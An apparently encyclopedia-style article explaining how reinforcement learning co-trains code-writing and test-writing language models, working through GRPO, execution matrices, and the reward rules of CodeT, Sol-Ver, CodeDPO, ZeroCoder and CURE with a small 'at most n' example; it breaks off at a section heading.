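# Co-evolving code generators and unit-test generators in reinforcement learning

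## Background: rewarding programs with tests that a model wrote

Co-evolving code generators and unit-test generators is a way to train language models to write software. A Coder writes programs for a task, and a Tester, which may be a separate model or the same one with a different prompt, writes unit tests for the same task. The results of running the programs on the tests determine which programs and tests become more likely in the next round. The approach grew out of two older practices, training a model on tests that came with the data and using model-written tests to pick the best of several finished programs.

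### Reinforcement learning from test results

To train a code generator with reinforcement learning, the trainer gives the model a task, samples several programs, runs each on a set of tests and scores it by the results. It then adjusts the model's weights so that higher-scoring programs become more probable. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "standard post-training recipe". Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text.

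A binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed, so it can distinguish between programs on a hard task even when none passes every test. Li and colleagues trained three base models under both rewards and found no reliable advantage for pass rate. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a single attempt solved 46.4% of the held-out problems after binary training and 44.2% after pass-rate training. They explain the result by arguing that pass rate is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct, because a brute-force shortcut can pass most tests and a program that needs only one small fix can fail most of them.

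A common rule for the weight update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect and compares each attempt with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task. If the group's rewards are R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

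$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Training makes every token (word fragment) of an attempt more probable if the attempt's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Other terms in the objective limit how far the model moves in one step and how far it drifts from its starting point. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and two of eight programs pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58.

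If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes, and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact update for pass/fail rewards. When k of G attempts pass, the update is the contrast between passing and failing attempts multiplied by √(k(G−k))/G. This multiplier is zero when all attempts pass or all fail, 0.33 when one of eight passes, and 0.5 when half pass.

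Unanimous groups, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, are common. If each attempt passes with probability p, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1−p)^G. For eight attempts, this is under 1% when the model solves the task half the time, but about 66% when it solves the task one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight across the 215,608 problems of Big-Math, a dataset with recorded solve rates. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports equal rewards in 58.77% of training steps in a GRPO run on a mathematics dataset, with the share rising as training went on. One remedy, from *DAPO* (2025), is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling. Adding this step raised *DAPO*'s score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50.

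Those figures come from mathematics, where the answer key is fixed. In code, the tests help determine whether programs in a group get different rewards. A test that every program passes or every program fails adds nothing to the comparison. Whoever writes the tests therefore has a lot of control over what the Coder can learn.

### Why a model writes the tests

High-quality test cases "are not readily available", according to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes an early system for programming competitions. The AlphaCode team produced extra tests by altering existing inputs. Even carefully curated benchmarks typically have only three to five tests per question, according to *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), too few to tell a correct program from one that handles only the common inputs.

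Test suites that check too little can reward wrong programs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for code training in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Taking more samples does not average out such errors, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Larger software tasks have the same problem. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that about a quarter of the code changes that passed the tests were wrong.

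It is less clear how much damage this does. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) mixed problems with weak tests into a training set, and separately mixed in problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution. Both harmed training, with outcomes ranging from an early plateau to complete collapse. However, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found little change from adding tests. The new tests caught a quarter of the incorrect code changes that had been passing, and training with them lowered the reward by 13 points on the affected tasks. Using them to re-grade the work of a model trained without them lowered its reward by about as much, which suggests that the new tests changed the grading more than they changed the model. Adding tests evidently does not guarantee a better Coder.

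The remaining complaint is that a supplied test suite stays fixed while the model changes. Once the Coder passes every test, all the programs in a group get the same reward, so the rewards carry no further information. A model that writes tests can in principle produce as many as the trainer wants and make them harder as the programs improve, but it can also write incorrect tests.

### The two halves of a unit test

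A unit test is an input together with the output that a correct program should return for it. In Python it is often an assertion, such as `assert count([2, 5, 5, 9], 6) == 3`, where the list and the 6 are the input and the 3 is the expected output. The survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) treats inputs and expected outputs separately because they draw on different knowledge. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever determines whether a program's result is correct.

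Test inputs are easier for a model to write than expected outputs. The task description usually specifies the input format, and a program can check whether an input is well formed. In *ACE* (2026), the model writes only inputs, and the method uses how the candidate programs behave on them.

The expected output is harder to generate because it is a claim about correct behaviour. *DuET* (2026), which treats predicting expected outputs as a separate problem, starts from the easy case, where a correct program is available and can be run on the input to get the output. During training, the Coder often hasn't produced a correct program yet, so the Tester has to work out the output from the description.

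That is still less work than solving the whole task, at least sometimes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, make this a main argument for learned testers, because a model can often work out the answer for one small input without finding the general algorithm. They also show how such tests go wrong, using three tests generated for one task. One has a false expected output, one is correct but so simple that incorrect programs pass it, and one is both correct and demanding.

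Human-curated tests can also be unreliable. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) took the solutions listed as correct in CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and ran them against the collection's own tests. For 35 of 122 problems, some of those solutions failed, partly because some tests accept only one output when the problem allows several.

### The execution matrix

A small example makes the rewards concrete. The task is "count the values in the list that are at most n", and the list is [2, 5, 5, 9]. The Coder has written three programs:

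- Program A counts the values up to and including n, which is correct.
- Program B counts the values strictly below n.
- Program C returns the length of the list.

The Tester has written three tests. T1 has n = 6 and expects 3. T2 has n = 5 and expects 3. T3 also has n = 5 but expects 1, which is wrong because 2, 5 and 5 are all at most 5. Running every program on every test gives an execution matrix, with a 1 for each pass and a 0 for each failure.

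| | T1: n = 6, expects 3 | T2: n = 5, expects 3 | T3: n = 5, expects 1 (wrong) | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A (at most n) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Program B (below n) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Program C (list length) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest way to use such a matrix is Best-of-N, which samples N programs, adds up each row, and keeps the program with the highest total. Here it rejects C, but A and B tie at two. T1 can't distinguish them because no value in the list equals 6, so both readings give 3. T2 and T3 use the input n = 5, which does distinguish them, but the Tester gave one test the correct expected output and the other a false one. The matrix shows that these two tests contradict each other, but not which one to discard.

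When the reward is the number of tests passed, A and B tie, and GRPO gives them an advantage of +0.71 each and C −1.41. The update therefore pushes the Coder towards the wrong program as strongly as towards the correct one. Without T3, whose expected output is false, the rewards would be 2, 1 and 0, and the advantages would be +1.22, 0 and −1.22. With a binary reward, which requires passing every test, all three programs score zero because none can pass both T2 and T3, so the group produces no update.

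### From choosing programs to training on them

Researchers first used model-written tests to choose among programs, without any training. The best-known method is *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. It used one model to write both the programs and the tests. The prompt for programs contained the function header and description. The prompt for tests added an empty function body, a comment about checking the function's correctness, and the word "assert" for the model to continue. Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed the worked examples from the description so that the model could not copy them. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, they generated 100 programs and up to 500 tests per problem.

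CodeT groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and scores each group by the number of programs in it times the number of tests they pass, instead of simply adding up the rows. In the matrix above, A and B each form a group of one that passes two tests, so each group scores 2. If the Coder had written a second, differently written correct program, A's group would score 4 and win. The method assumes that correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones tend to be wrong in different ways. It fails when many programs and tests share one misreading of the task.

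A HumanEval task resembles the "at most n" example. It asks for a program that returns true if all numbers in a list are below a threshold. One group of 30 programs wrongly accepted a number equal to the threshold and passed 226 generated tests, while the correct group of 61 programs passed 218. Best-of-N, which picks the program that passes the most tests, would have chosen from the wrong group. Ranking the groups by the number of programs times the number of tests passed put the correct group first.

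With code-davinci-002, the strongest model in the study, this selection raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single answer from 47.0% to 65.8%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, the share rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. These gains came from choosing better among programs the model had already written, and they depended on the quality of the tests. When Chen and colleagues replaced weaker models' own tests with tests from code-davinci-002, CodeGen-Mono-16B's score rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. They called a test "toxic" if some generated program passes it while the correct solution fails it. T3 is toxic because B passes it and A, the correct solution, fails it.

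If better tests find better programs, it makes sense to train the Tester too. Early efforts, including O1-Coder and UTGen, fine-tuned models on tests derived from known correct programs. In 2025, Wang and colleagues introduced CURE, which uses the execution matrix to reward both roles. A single model writes a batch of programs and a batch of tests for each task, and the trainer runs every program on every test. The rows of the matrix yield a reward for each program, and the columns yield a reward for each test. The trainer then updates the model once as a Coder and once as a Tester. In Code-A1, Wang and colleagues instead use two separate models and update both with GRPO.

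Co-evolution here means that both roles receive updates from the same executions. This excludes CodeT, which changes no weights, and a Coder that trains against a frozen set of generated tests. In the experiments in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026), training one role mainly improved that role, while joint training improved both. Co-trained models can still be used for selection. In *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, Nunez and Najafirad (2026) used theirs in the CodeT ranking procedure and gained 3.5 points.

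Training both roles at once also makes the arrangement delicate. The programs that score well in one round influence which programs fill the rows of the next round's matrix, and the tests that score well influence which tests fill its columns. To keep a reference that doesn't change, CURE also runs every program on the ground-truth tests that come with the training data. Without such tests, or some other outside check, the trainer can reward only agreement between programs and tests, and in the matrix above B agrees with the tests as often as A does.

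## Training on agreement between code and tests

The scheme that uses the least outside information keeps the programs and tests that agree with each other and trains both the coding and testing roles on them. *Learning to Solve and Verify* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a scheme, Sol-Ver, in which a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, acts as both Coder and Tester. Sol-Ver uses no ground-truth tests, no reference programs and no larger model as a grader.

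### One round of Sol-Ver

The model first writes its own tasks. Each prompt contains a random snippet of open-source code for inspiration and a problem statement from an existing collection, whose style the model can imitate. The same task can therefore be written as a plain instruction to remove an element from a list or as a story about a librarian removing a scroll. The model then adds a function signature to each task. After removing duplicates, Lin and colleagues had 103,280 tasks.

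For each problem, the model samples several programs, explaining its reasoning in comments. It writes the tests in two steps. First it lists the cases the tests should cover, such as an ordinary list and an empty one, and writes inputs for them. Then it works out the output for each input several times and takes the most frequent answer as the expected output. The prompts for both steps include the task description and the function signature but no program.

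In the earlier "at most n" example, T2 and T3 had the same input, n = 5, but expected 3 and 1. A majority vote removes this contradiction by keeping only the more frequent answer, which may still be wrong. Lin and colleagues checked the untrained model's tests against correct programs on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. With written reasoning and voting, the correct program passed the whole test set in 31.4% of cases, up from 18.6% without them, so more than two thirds of the sets still contained a bad test.

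The trainer then runs the programs on the tests. Only a program that passes all of them counts as agreeing with them.

### The decision rule

When a program fails a test, the failure doesn't show which of the two is wrong. Sol-Ver settles the matter with the following rule:

- If at least one program passes all the generated tests for a problem, the trainer assumes that this program and the tests are correct.
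- Other sampled programs that fail these tests become rejected examples for the Coder.
- For each accepted test, the trainer goes back to the answers sampled for the vote. Every answer that differs from the accepted output becomes a rejected test with the same input.

If no program passes everything, the problem yields no agreed pair.

Suppose the vote for n = 5 gives 3, so the tests are T1 and T2. Program A, which correctly counts values up to and including n, passes both. Programs B and C become rejected examples, as does any test that expects 1 for n = 5. Now suppose the vote gives 1, so the tests are T1 and T3. Program B passes both, although it wrongly leaves out values equal to n. The correct program A becomes a rejected example, and the correct output 3 becomes a rejected test. One false expected output has reversed the training signal for both the code generator and the test generator.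 The trainer cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both of them one program passes every test and the other two fail.

### Fine-tuning and preference training

Sol-Ver first trains the model on the accepted pairs with supervised fine-tuning, which makes it more likely to give the target answer to each prompt. The model learns from one mixed dataset to write the accepted programs as a Coder and the accepted tests as a Tester.

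Fine-tuning uses no negative examples, which can be a weakness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CodeDPO*, found that fine-tuning a small model on correct programs also made incorrect programs more probable. Sol-Ver therefore adds a second stage, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model as a reference and measures how far the trained model has moved from it on each answer. The loss for one pair is

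$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the probability that the trained model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the frozen copy gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The two models are identical at the start, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. CodeDPO, which also uses preference training, adds a fine-tuning term on the preferred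 answer for stability.

Each pair for the Coder contains a program that passed all the tests and one that failed. Each pair for the Tester contains the expected output that was accepted and an answer that lost the vote. The Tester therefore learns to favour its own majority answer whenever some program confirms it. This helps when the majority is right, but when a minority answer is correct, training makes that answer rarer in the next round.

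The updated model then repeats the process with new programs and tests. After three rounds, Lin and colleagues' model solved more problems and predicted outputs more accurately than at the start. In one example, a function converts seconds to whole minutes. For an input of 3,781 seconds, the model predicted 3 after the first round, 61 after the second and 63, the correct answer, after the third.

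To be included in the third round's data, programs also had to pass tests from both the first-round and second-round models. On MBPP, this raised test accuracy only from 51.0% to 51.1%. The second model is derived from the first, so their tests are hardly independent.

### When agreement is evidence of correctness

The rule treats a program and a test set as correct if they match. Like CodeT, it relies on incorrect programs rarely behaving alike. *UCoder* (2025), which also groups programs by their behaviour, describes this as "correctness is singular while incorrectness is diverse". Chen and colleagues also stated the condition that the programs and tests are independent random samples.

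An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose a set has five tests, and each has an independent 80% chance of a correct expected output. A correct program passes the whole set with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An incorrect program that gives wrong outputs on two of the five inputs can pass only if the Tester's expected outputs contain the same two errors. If each match has a 5% chance, the program passes with probability 0.05² × 0.8³, or about 0.1%. A program that passes is therefore much more likely to be correct, unless incorrect programs are hundreds of times more common.

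The inference fails if the tests miss the error. An incorrect program that gives the right output on all five inputs passes 33% of the time, the same as a correct one. The inference also fails if the Coder and the Tester make related errors. If both misread the task in the same way, the chance of a match on each of the two inputs might be 60%, and the incorrect program then passes about 18% of the time. Sol-Ver uses the same weights for both roles, and nothing in the procedure makes their mistakes independent.

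Such failures are common in practice. With one of their weaker models, Chen and colleagues found that CodeT ranked an incorrect group of programs first on 53 of 164 problems, even though the model had also written a correct program. They attributed about a fifth of these cases to issues such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the description. In CURE, Wang and colleagues avoid such failures by relying on ground-truth tests, so a false generated test cannot promote an incorrect program.

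Sol-Ver's invented problems have no answer key, so the share of accepted pairs that were wrong is unknown, but MBPP allows a rough comparison. In the first round, 45% of the invented problems had a program that passed all the tests, but only 31.4% of the untrained model's test sets on MBPP were entirely correct. If the invented problems were as hard as MBPP, at least 14 in every 100 of them would have entered the training data with a bad test. The invented problems may have been easier, since the model wrote them.

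A strict rule also throws away a lot of data. In the example above, a correct program fails the test set two times out of three. Lin and colleagues therefore tried looser rules that required the preferred program to pass only a certain share of the tests and the rejected program to pass fewer. They compared the results after one round on MBPP and LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of competition problems.

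| Share of tests the preferred program must pass | Preference pairs | MBPP problems solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0 | 25,525 | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| More than half | 20,457 | 37.0% | 25.8% |
| More than three quarters | 13,158 | 40.8% | 26.2% |
| All (Sol-Ver) | 12,525 | 40.8% | 26.0% |

The untrained model solved 38.6% and 18.2%, so the two loosest rules made it worse on MBPP despite supplying far more pairs. Requiring three-quarters agreement worked about as well as requiring full agreement, but it added only 633 pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much imperfect agreement a trainer can tolerate.

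Lin and colleagues also used the untrained model's voted tests to choose among finished programs on MBPP, and the score fell from 38.6% to 35.0%. Tests too poor for selection could still support training, probably because the trainer can skip the 55% of problems without an agreed pair, whereas selection has to return a program for every problem.

### Branch coverage and varied outputs

One of Sol-Ver's two safeguards against tests that miss errors is to sample more tests than it needs and keep a subset that maximises branch coverage. A branch is one of the paths a program can take at a decision point, such as either side of an "if" statement. Tests that run only one side can't catch mistakes on the other.

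Coverage is a limited safeguard, because running a line doesn't check that it is right. Both A and B compare each value in the list with n. T1, with n = 6, sends 2, 5 and 5 down one branch and 9 down the other, so this single test covers both branches of both programs but still can't distinguish them. Coverage also measures only the code that exists, so if a program has no special handling for an empty list, full coverage doesn't require a test for one. Liang and colleagues give the example of a function that should return a sorted copy of a list without changing the original. A test can run every line and confirm the order without checking whether the original changed.

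The second safeguard is to choose tests with varied expected outputs. Suppose the list is still [2, 5, 5, 9] and the tests use n = 9, 12 and 20. The expected output is 4 each time, so a program that always returns 4 passes all three, and so does program C, which returns the length of the list. Both fail a further test with n = 6, where the expected output is 3. The danger is greatest for yes-or-no tasks, where a program that always returns "true" passes any set of tests that all expect "true". Varied outputs rule out constant programs, but a program with a subtler mistake can still pass.

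### Two acceptance rules from 2024

Sol-Ver had precursors that used agreement less strictly. CodeDPO ranks programs and tests by letting each support the other. It borrows the idea from PageRank, an algorithm that ranks web pages by the links they receive from other highly ranked pages. Every program c and test t starts with a score of 1, and the scores then change by

$$s_{k}(c) = (1-d)\,s_{k-1}(c) + d\sum_{t\,\text{passed by}\,c} s_{k-1}(t)$$

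$$s_{k}(t) = (1-d)\,s_{k-1}(t) + d\sum_{c\,\text{passing}\,t} s_{k-1}(c)$$

A program's score rises more when it passes a test that other high-scoring programs also pass. Zhang and colleagues sampled 15 programs and tests for each task, set the damping factor d to 0.85 and repeated the score update ten times. They then paired a high-ranked program with a low-ranked one for DPO and dropped pairs with nearly equal scores.

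In the original example, A and B each pass two tests and remain tied. Suppose the Coder adds D, a second correct program that behaves like A. A, B and D each pass two tests, but two programs now pass T2 and only one passes T3. After two updates, A and D score about 4.1, B scores 3.4 and C scores 0.02. If D had made B's mistake instead, B would have scored higher than A.

As with simple pass counts, a test that every program passes doesn't change the order. Zhang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between several rankings and the programs' true accuracy on HumanEval, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.86 for mutual ranking, 0.77 for counting passed tests and 0.61 for requiring a program to pass all tests. The last result is only rough evidence against Sol-Ver's rule, because Sol-Ver first votes on expected outputs and can skip a problem when there is no agreement.

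CodeDPO uses its ranking to train only the Coder. Lin and colleagues argue that the quality of the initial tests therefore limits the quality of the data, and that training the Tester removes this limit. Their experiments compare Sol-Ver with its base model and earlier training stages, so they don't test this argument against CodeDPO.

*Self-play with Execution Feedback* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoIF, which applies agreement to general instructions, such as a limit on the length of an answer. A model writes several small programs that check whether an answer obeys the instruction, along with test cases for these checkers. AutoIF keeps a test case if more than half of the checkers handle it correctly, and keeps a checker if it handles more than half of the test cases correctly. Lin and colleagues cite this cross-check as a model for their own rule.

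Requiring majority support can remove the most useful test. In the three-program example, this rule keeps T1 because two of the three programs pass it, and removes T2 and T3 because only one program passes each. It also keeps programs A and B, which each pass two of the three tests, even though one of the removed tests exposed B's mistake.

AutoIF compensates with a check that Sol-Ver lacks. The model translates each checker back into an instruction, and a separate classifier discards the example if the result contradicts the original. This tests the checker against the instruction itself rather than against other generated code. On one measure of instruction following, removing this step lowered the score by 1.7 points, while removing the cross-check between checkers and test cases lowered it by 3.0.

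For preference training, Dong and colleagues labeled an answer as preferred if more than half of the checkers accepted it and as rejected if none did. They left out the answers in between, which makes it less likely that one faulty checker decides the label.

### Agreement as an online reward

In each round, Sol-Ver generates a whole dataset, fine-tunes on it and then runs preference training. It doesn't sample new examples as the weights change within a round, so it isn't online reinforcement learning. An online method such as GRPO updates the weights after every small batch of attempts.

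It belongs to the same family because execution results determine what both roles learn. Training makes programs and tests that agree more probable and those that disagree less probable, and the updated model writes the programs and tests for the next round. CodeDPO does not complete this loop because it does not train a Tester. One AutoIF variant repeatedly samples fresh answers, which worked better than training on a fixed set of pairs, but its checkers stay the same.

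*ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement as a reward for GRPO. For each problem, one model writes eight programs and eight tests. A selection rule, such as CodeT's grouping, picks a subset of programs from the execution matrix. The Coder receives 1 for each program in this subset and 0 for any other. The trainer then draws one selected program at random, and the Tester receives 1 for each test that this program passes. This is the simplest form of agreement reward, because each role is judged only against the other's output.

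A test that checks nothing earns the full reward under this rule, so Fan and colleagues added a bonus for tests that catch deliberately altered programs. Before training, they also removed problems whose execution matrices had too little variety, keeping only those with a rank (the number of linearly independent rows) of at least 2. This excluded matrices of all ones, which have rank 1, and matrices of all zeros, which have rank 0. Between 990 and 1,396 of the 5,000 problems remained, depending on the model.

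Fan and colleagues also trained only the Coder, using generated tests. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average coding score fell from 34.7% to 31.1% when the tests stayed fixed and to 32.9% when the model wrote new ones during training. When they trained both the Coder and the Tester, the score rose to between 35.1% and 39.8%, depending on the selection rule. This supports training the Tester, but the rewards also differed, because the Coder-only runs required a program to pass every test, while ZeroCoder rewarded programs in the selected group.

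Agreement can also become a less reliable guide as training proceeds. Fan and colleagues used the official tests to track the share of selected programs that were incorrect. Under fixed selection rules, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose, because the rules' assumptions about how often programs and tests are right no longer fitted the changed model. They therefore readjusted the selection rule before every step, using ten problems with trusted programs and tests. The average coding score reached 42.2%, compared with at most 37.4% for fixed rules that used the same ten problems only for extra rewards. One fixed rule scored 39.8% without these problems and 37.1% with them, so gaps of two or three points may be chance. The advantage of readjustment is larger than that, but it depends on trusted information that pure agreement training was meant to avoid.

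## Rewarding tests that separate correct from incorrect programs

ZeroCoder's selection rule worked best when the trainer could readjust it on ten problems with trusted tests. CURE (Wang et al., NeurIPS 2025) relies on trusted tests for every training task to determine which sampled programs count as correct. It then rewards a generated test if the correct programs pass it and the wrong ones fail it.

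### Reward precision

Wang and colleagues define "reward precision" as the probability that a correct program passes more generated tests than a wrong one. They design the Tester's reward to raise this probability, so that Best-of-N picks a correct program more often. In the "at most n" matrix, the correct program A outscores C but only ties with B.

A false test does no harm if every program fails it. For example, A, B and C would all fail a test that expects 7 for n = 5, so that test would leave their order unchanged. The damage comes when a wrong program passes a false test. Wang and colleagues warn that counting passed tests can become unreliable when test accuracy is low, when the task description is ambiguous, and when the task has only two possible outputs. On a yes-or-no task, a false test expects the opposite of the right answer, so every program that gets that input wrong passes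 the test.

### The effect of a single test

Reward precision depends on all the tests together, but training needs a separate reward for each one. Wang and colleagues therefore work out how a single test changes the gap between a correct program and a wrong one, using three probabilities:

- p_u is the probability that a generated test is correct.
- p_01 is the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test.
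- p_00 is the probability that a wrong program passes a false test.

In p_01 and p_00, the first digit describes the program and the second the test, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct program always passes a correct test and never passes an incorrect one, so p_11 = 1 and p_10 = 0. That leaves four cases.

| Test | Correct program | Wrong program | Probability | Change in the correct program's lead |
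|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | passes | fails | p_u(1 − p_01) | +1 |
| Correct | passes | passes | p_u p_01 | 0 |
| False | fails | passes | (1 − p_u)p_00 | −1 |
| False | fails | fails | (1 − p_u)(1 − p_00) | 0 |

Multiplying each change by its probability and adding the results gives the average change, μ:

$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

The first term is the probability that the test is correct and the wrong program fails it. The term after the minus sign is the probability that the test is false and the wrong program gives the same false answer. For programs A and B, T2 is an example of the helpful case and T3 of the harmful one.

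μ is the probability that a correct program passes a randomly chosen generated test, minus the probability that a wrong program does. The first probability is p_u, and the second is p_u p_01 + (1 − p_u)p_00.

A Tester can therefore be useful even when most of its tests are wrong. Suppose only 30% of its tests are correct, and a wrong program passes 40% of the correct tests and 10% of the false ones. Then μ = 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.11, and the correct program tends to pass more tests than the wrong one. If the wrong program passes 30% of the false tests instead, μ falls to −0.03 and the wrong program tends to pass more, even though test accuracy is still 30%.

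### What happens as tests are added

After m tests, the correct program's lead over the wrong one is the sum of m such changes, so it averages μm. Wang and colleagues prove that reward precision tends to 1 as m grows if and only if μ is positive. If μ is negative, reward precision tends to 0, so adding tests makes the selection worse. If μ is zero, reward precision tends to one half, provided the tests sometimes distinguish the two programs. μ is also zero when the Tester writes only correct tests that every program passes, but the programs then always tie.

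For positive μ, the theorem gives a lower bound:

$$P(\text{correct program outscores wrong program}) \ge 1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random numbers falls far below its average. The correct program fails to take the lead only if the sum falls at least μm below its average of μm. Each change minus μ is at most 2 in absolute value, so the inequality gives the exponent μ²m/8.

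The bound is very loose. With μ = 0.5 and 16 tests, it guarantees a reward precision of only 39%, and a 95% guarantee takes 96 tests. If every test is correct and the wrong program passes each one independently with probability 1/2, μ is also 0.5, but the correct program fails to pull ahead in 16 tests only if the wrong one passes all 16, a 1 in 65,536 chance. The proof is partly responsible for the looseness. Each change lies between −1 and 1, and for a range of that width the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality gives the exponent μ²m/2, which cuts the number of tests needed for the 95% guarantee from 96 to 24.

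The number of tests that the theorem's bound requires is proportional to 1/μ², so halving μ quadruples it. A Tester with μ = 0.11, as in the example above, would need about 2,000 tests for the 95% guarantee.

For this result, Wang and colleagues hold the two programs fixed, treat the generated tests as independent draws with the same probabilities, and assume that the chance of passing depends only on whether the program and the test are correct. In practice, a program with one subtle mistake passes far more correct tests than one that always returns the length of the list, so p_01 differs between programs. The probabilities also differ between tasks, so μ can be positive on average over a dataset but negative on a task that the model consistently misreads. On that task, adding tests would make the wrong program more likely to score higher.

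Correct programs can fail a test that accepts only one of several valid outputs. Reward precision compares one correct program with one wrong program, but Best-of-N must rank a correct program above all the wrong ones. With 15 wrong programs, the chance that at least one scores as high as the correct program or higher can be up to 15 times the chance for a single pair.

### How CURE rewards programs and tests

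CURE's single model writes black-box tests from the task description, without access to the programs under test. CURE prompts the model to write an accurate test that can distinguish correct from incorrect code. The prompt includes instructions to choose an input the model can handle reliably, work out the output step by step, and change the input if the output remains uncertain.

For each task, training proceeds as follows:

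1. The model writes 16 programs and 16 tests.
2. The trainer runs every program on the generated tests and on the ground-truth tests that come with the task.
3. Each program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes.
4. The trainer labels a program correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests and wrong if it fails any. It uses these labels to calculate a reward for each generated test.
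5. The trainer normalises the rewards within each group of attempts, as in GRPO, and updates the model first on the programs and then on the tests.

The generated tests therefore do not affect the Coder's reward. The Coder influences the Tester by supplying the programs it has to tell apart, but the Tester influences the Coder only through their shared weights.

To reward a test, Wang and colleagues estimate μ from that test's column in the execution matrix. They set the estimate of p_u to 1 if every correct program passes the test and to 0 otherwise. The share of wrong programs that fail the test is the estimate of 1 − p_01, and the share that pass it is the estimate of p_00. They then multiply the result by the number of wrong programs, which is the same for all tests of a task. This produces a simple rule:

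- If every correct program passes the test, its reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, its reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

As a formula, let c_l be 1 if program l is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let B_{l,k} be 1 if program l passes test k and 0 if it fails. With n programs, the reward for test k is

$$R_k = -\sum_{l=1}^{n}(1-c_l)B_{l,k} + \left(\prod_{l:\,c_l=1}B_{l,k}\right)\sum_{l=1}^{n}(1-c_l)$$

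The first sum counts the wrong programs that pass the test. The product is 1 if all correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise, and the last sum counts all the wrong programs.

The formula printed in the CURE paper differs from this one. Its product multiplies c_l B_{l,k} over all n programs, so a single wrong program makes the product zero. If no program is wrong, the last sum is zero. Either way, the positive part of the reward is zero, and no test can earn more than zero. The derivation in the appendix contains the same product, but this is evidently a notation error, because Wang and colleagues write that a test earns a positive reward when it "correctly passes all accurate solutions". Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also describe the reward in words that match the simple rule in *RLAnything*, a follow-up by four of CURE's five authors.

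In the "at most n" matrix, with A correct and B and C wrong, the two versions give these rewards:

| | T1: n = 6, expects 3 | T2: n = 5, expects 3 | T3: n = 5, expects 1 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A pass? | yes | yes | no |
| Wrong programs that pass | B | none | B |
| Wrong programs that fail | C | B and C | C |
| Reward by the rule in words | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Reward by the printed formula | −1 | 0 | −1 |

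GRPO normalises the rewards of 1, 2 and −1 for T1, T2 and T3 to advantages of about +0.27, +1.07 and −1.34. Training then makes T2 much more likely, T1 slightly more likely, and T3 less likely. The printed formula would treat the correct test T1 the same as the incorrect test T3.

The reward also equals the total lead that a test gives a correct program over the wrong ones. T1 puts A ahead of C but not B, so it earns 1. T2 puts A ahead of both, so it earns 2. T3 puts A behind B and level with C, so it earns −1. A test that expects 0 for an empty list is correct, but it earns 0 because all three programs pass it. An incorrect test that every program fails also earns 0. The reward therefore reflects how much a test helps select correct programs, and only indirectly whether the test itself is correct.

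### Ground-truth tests without ground-truth code

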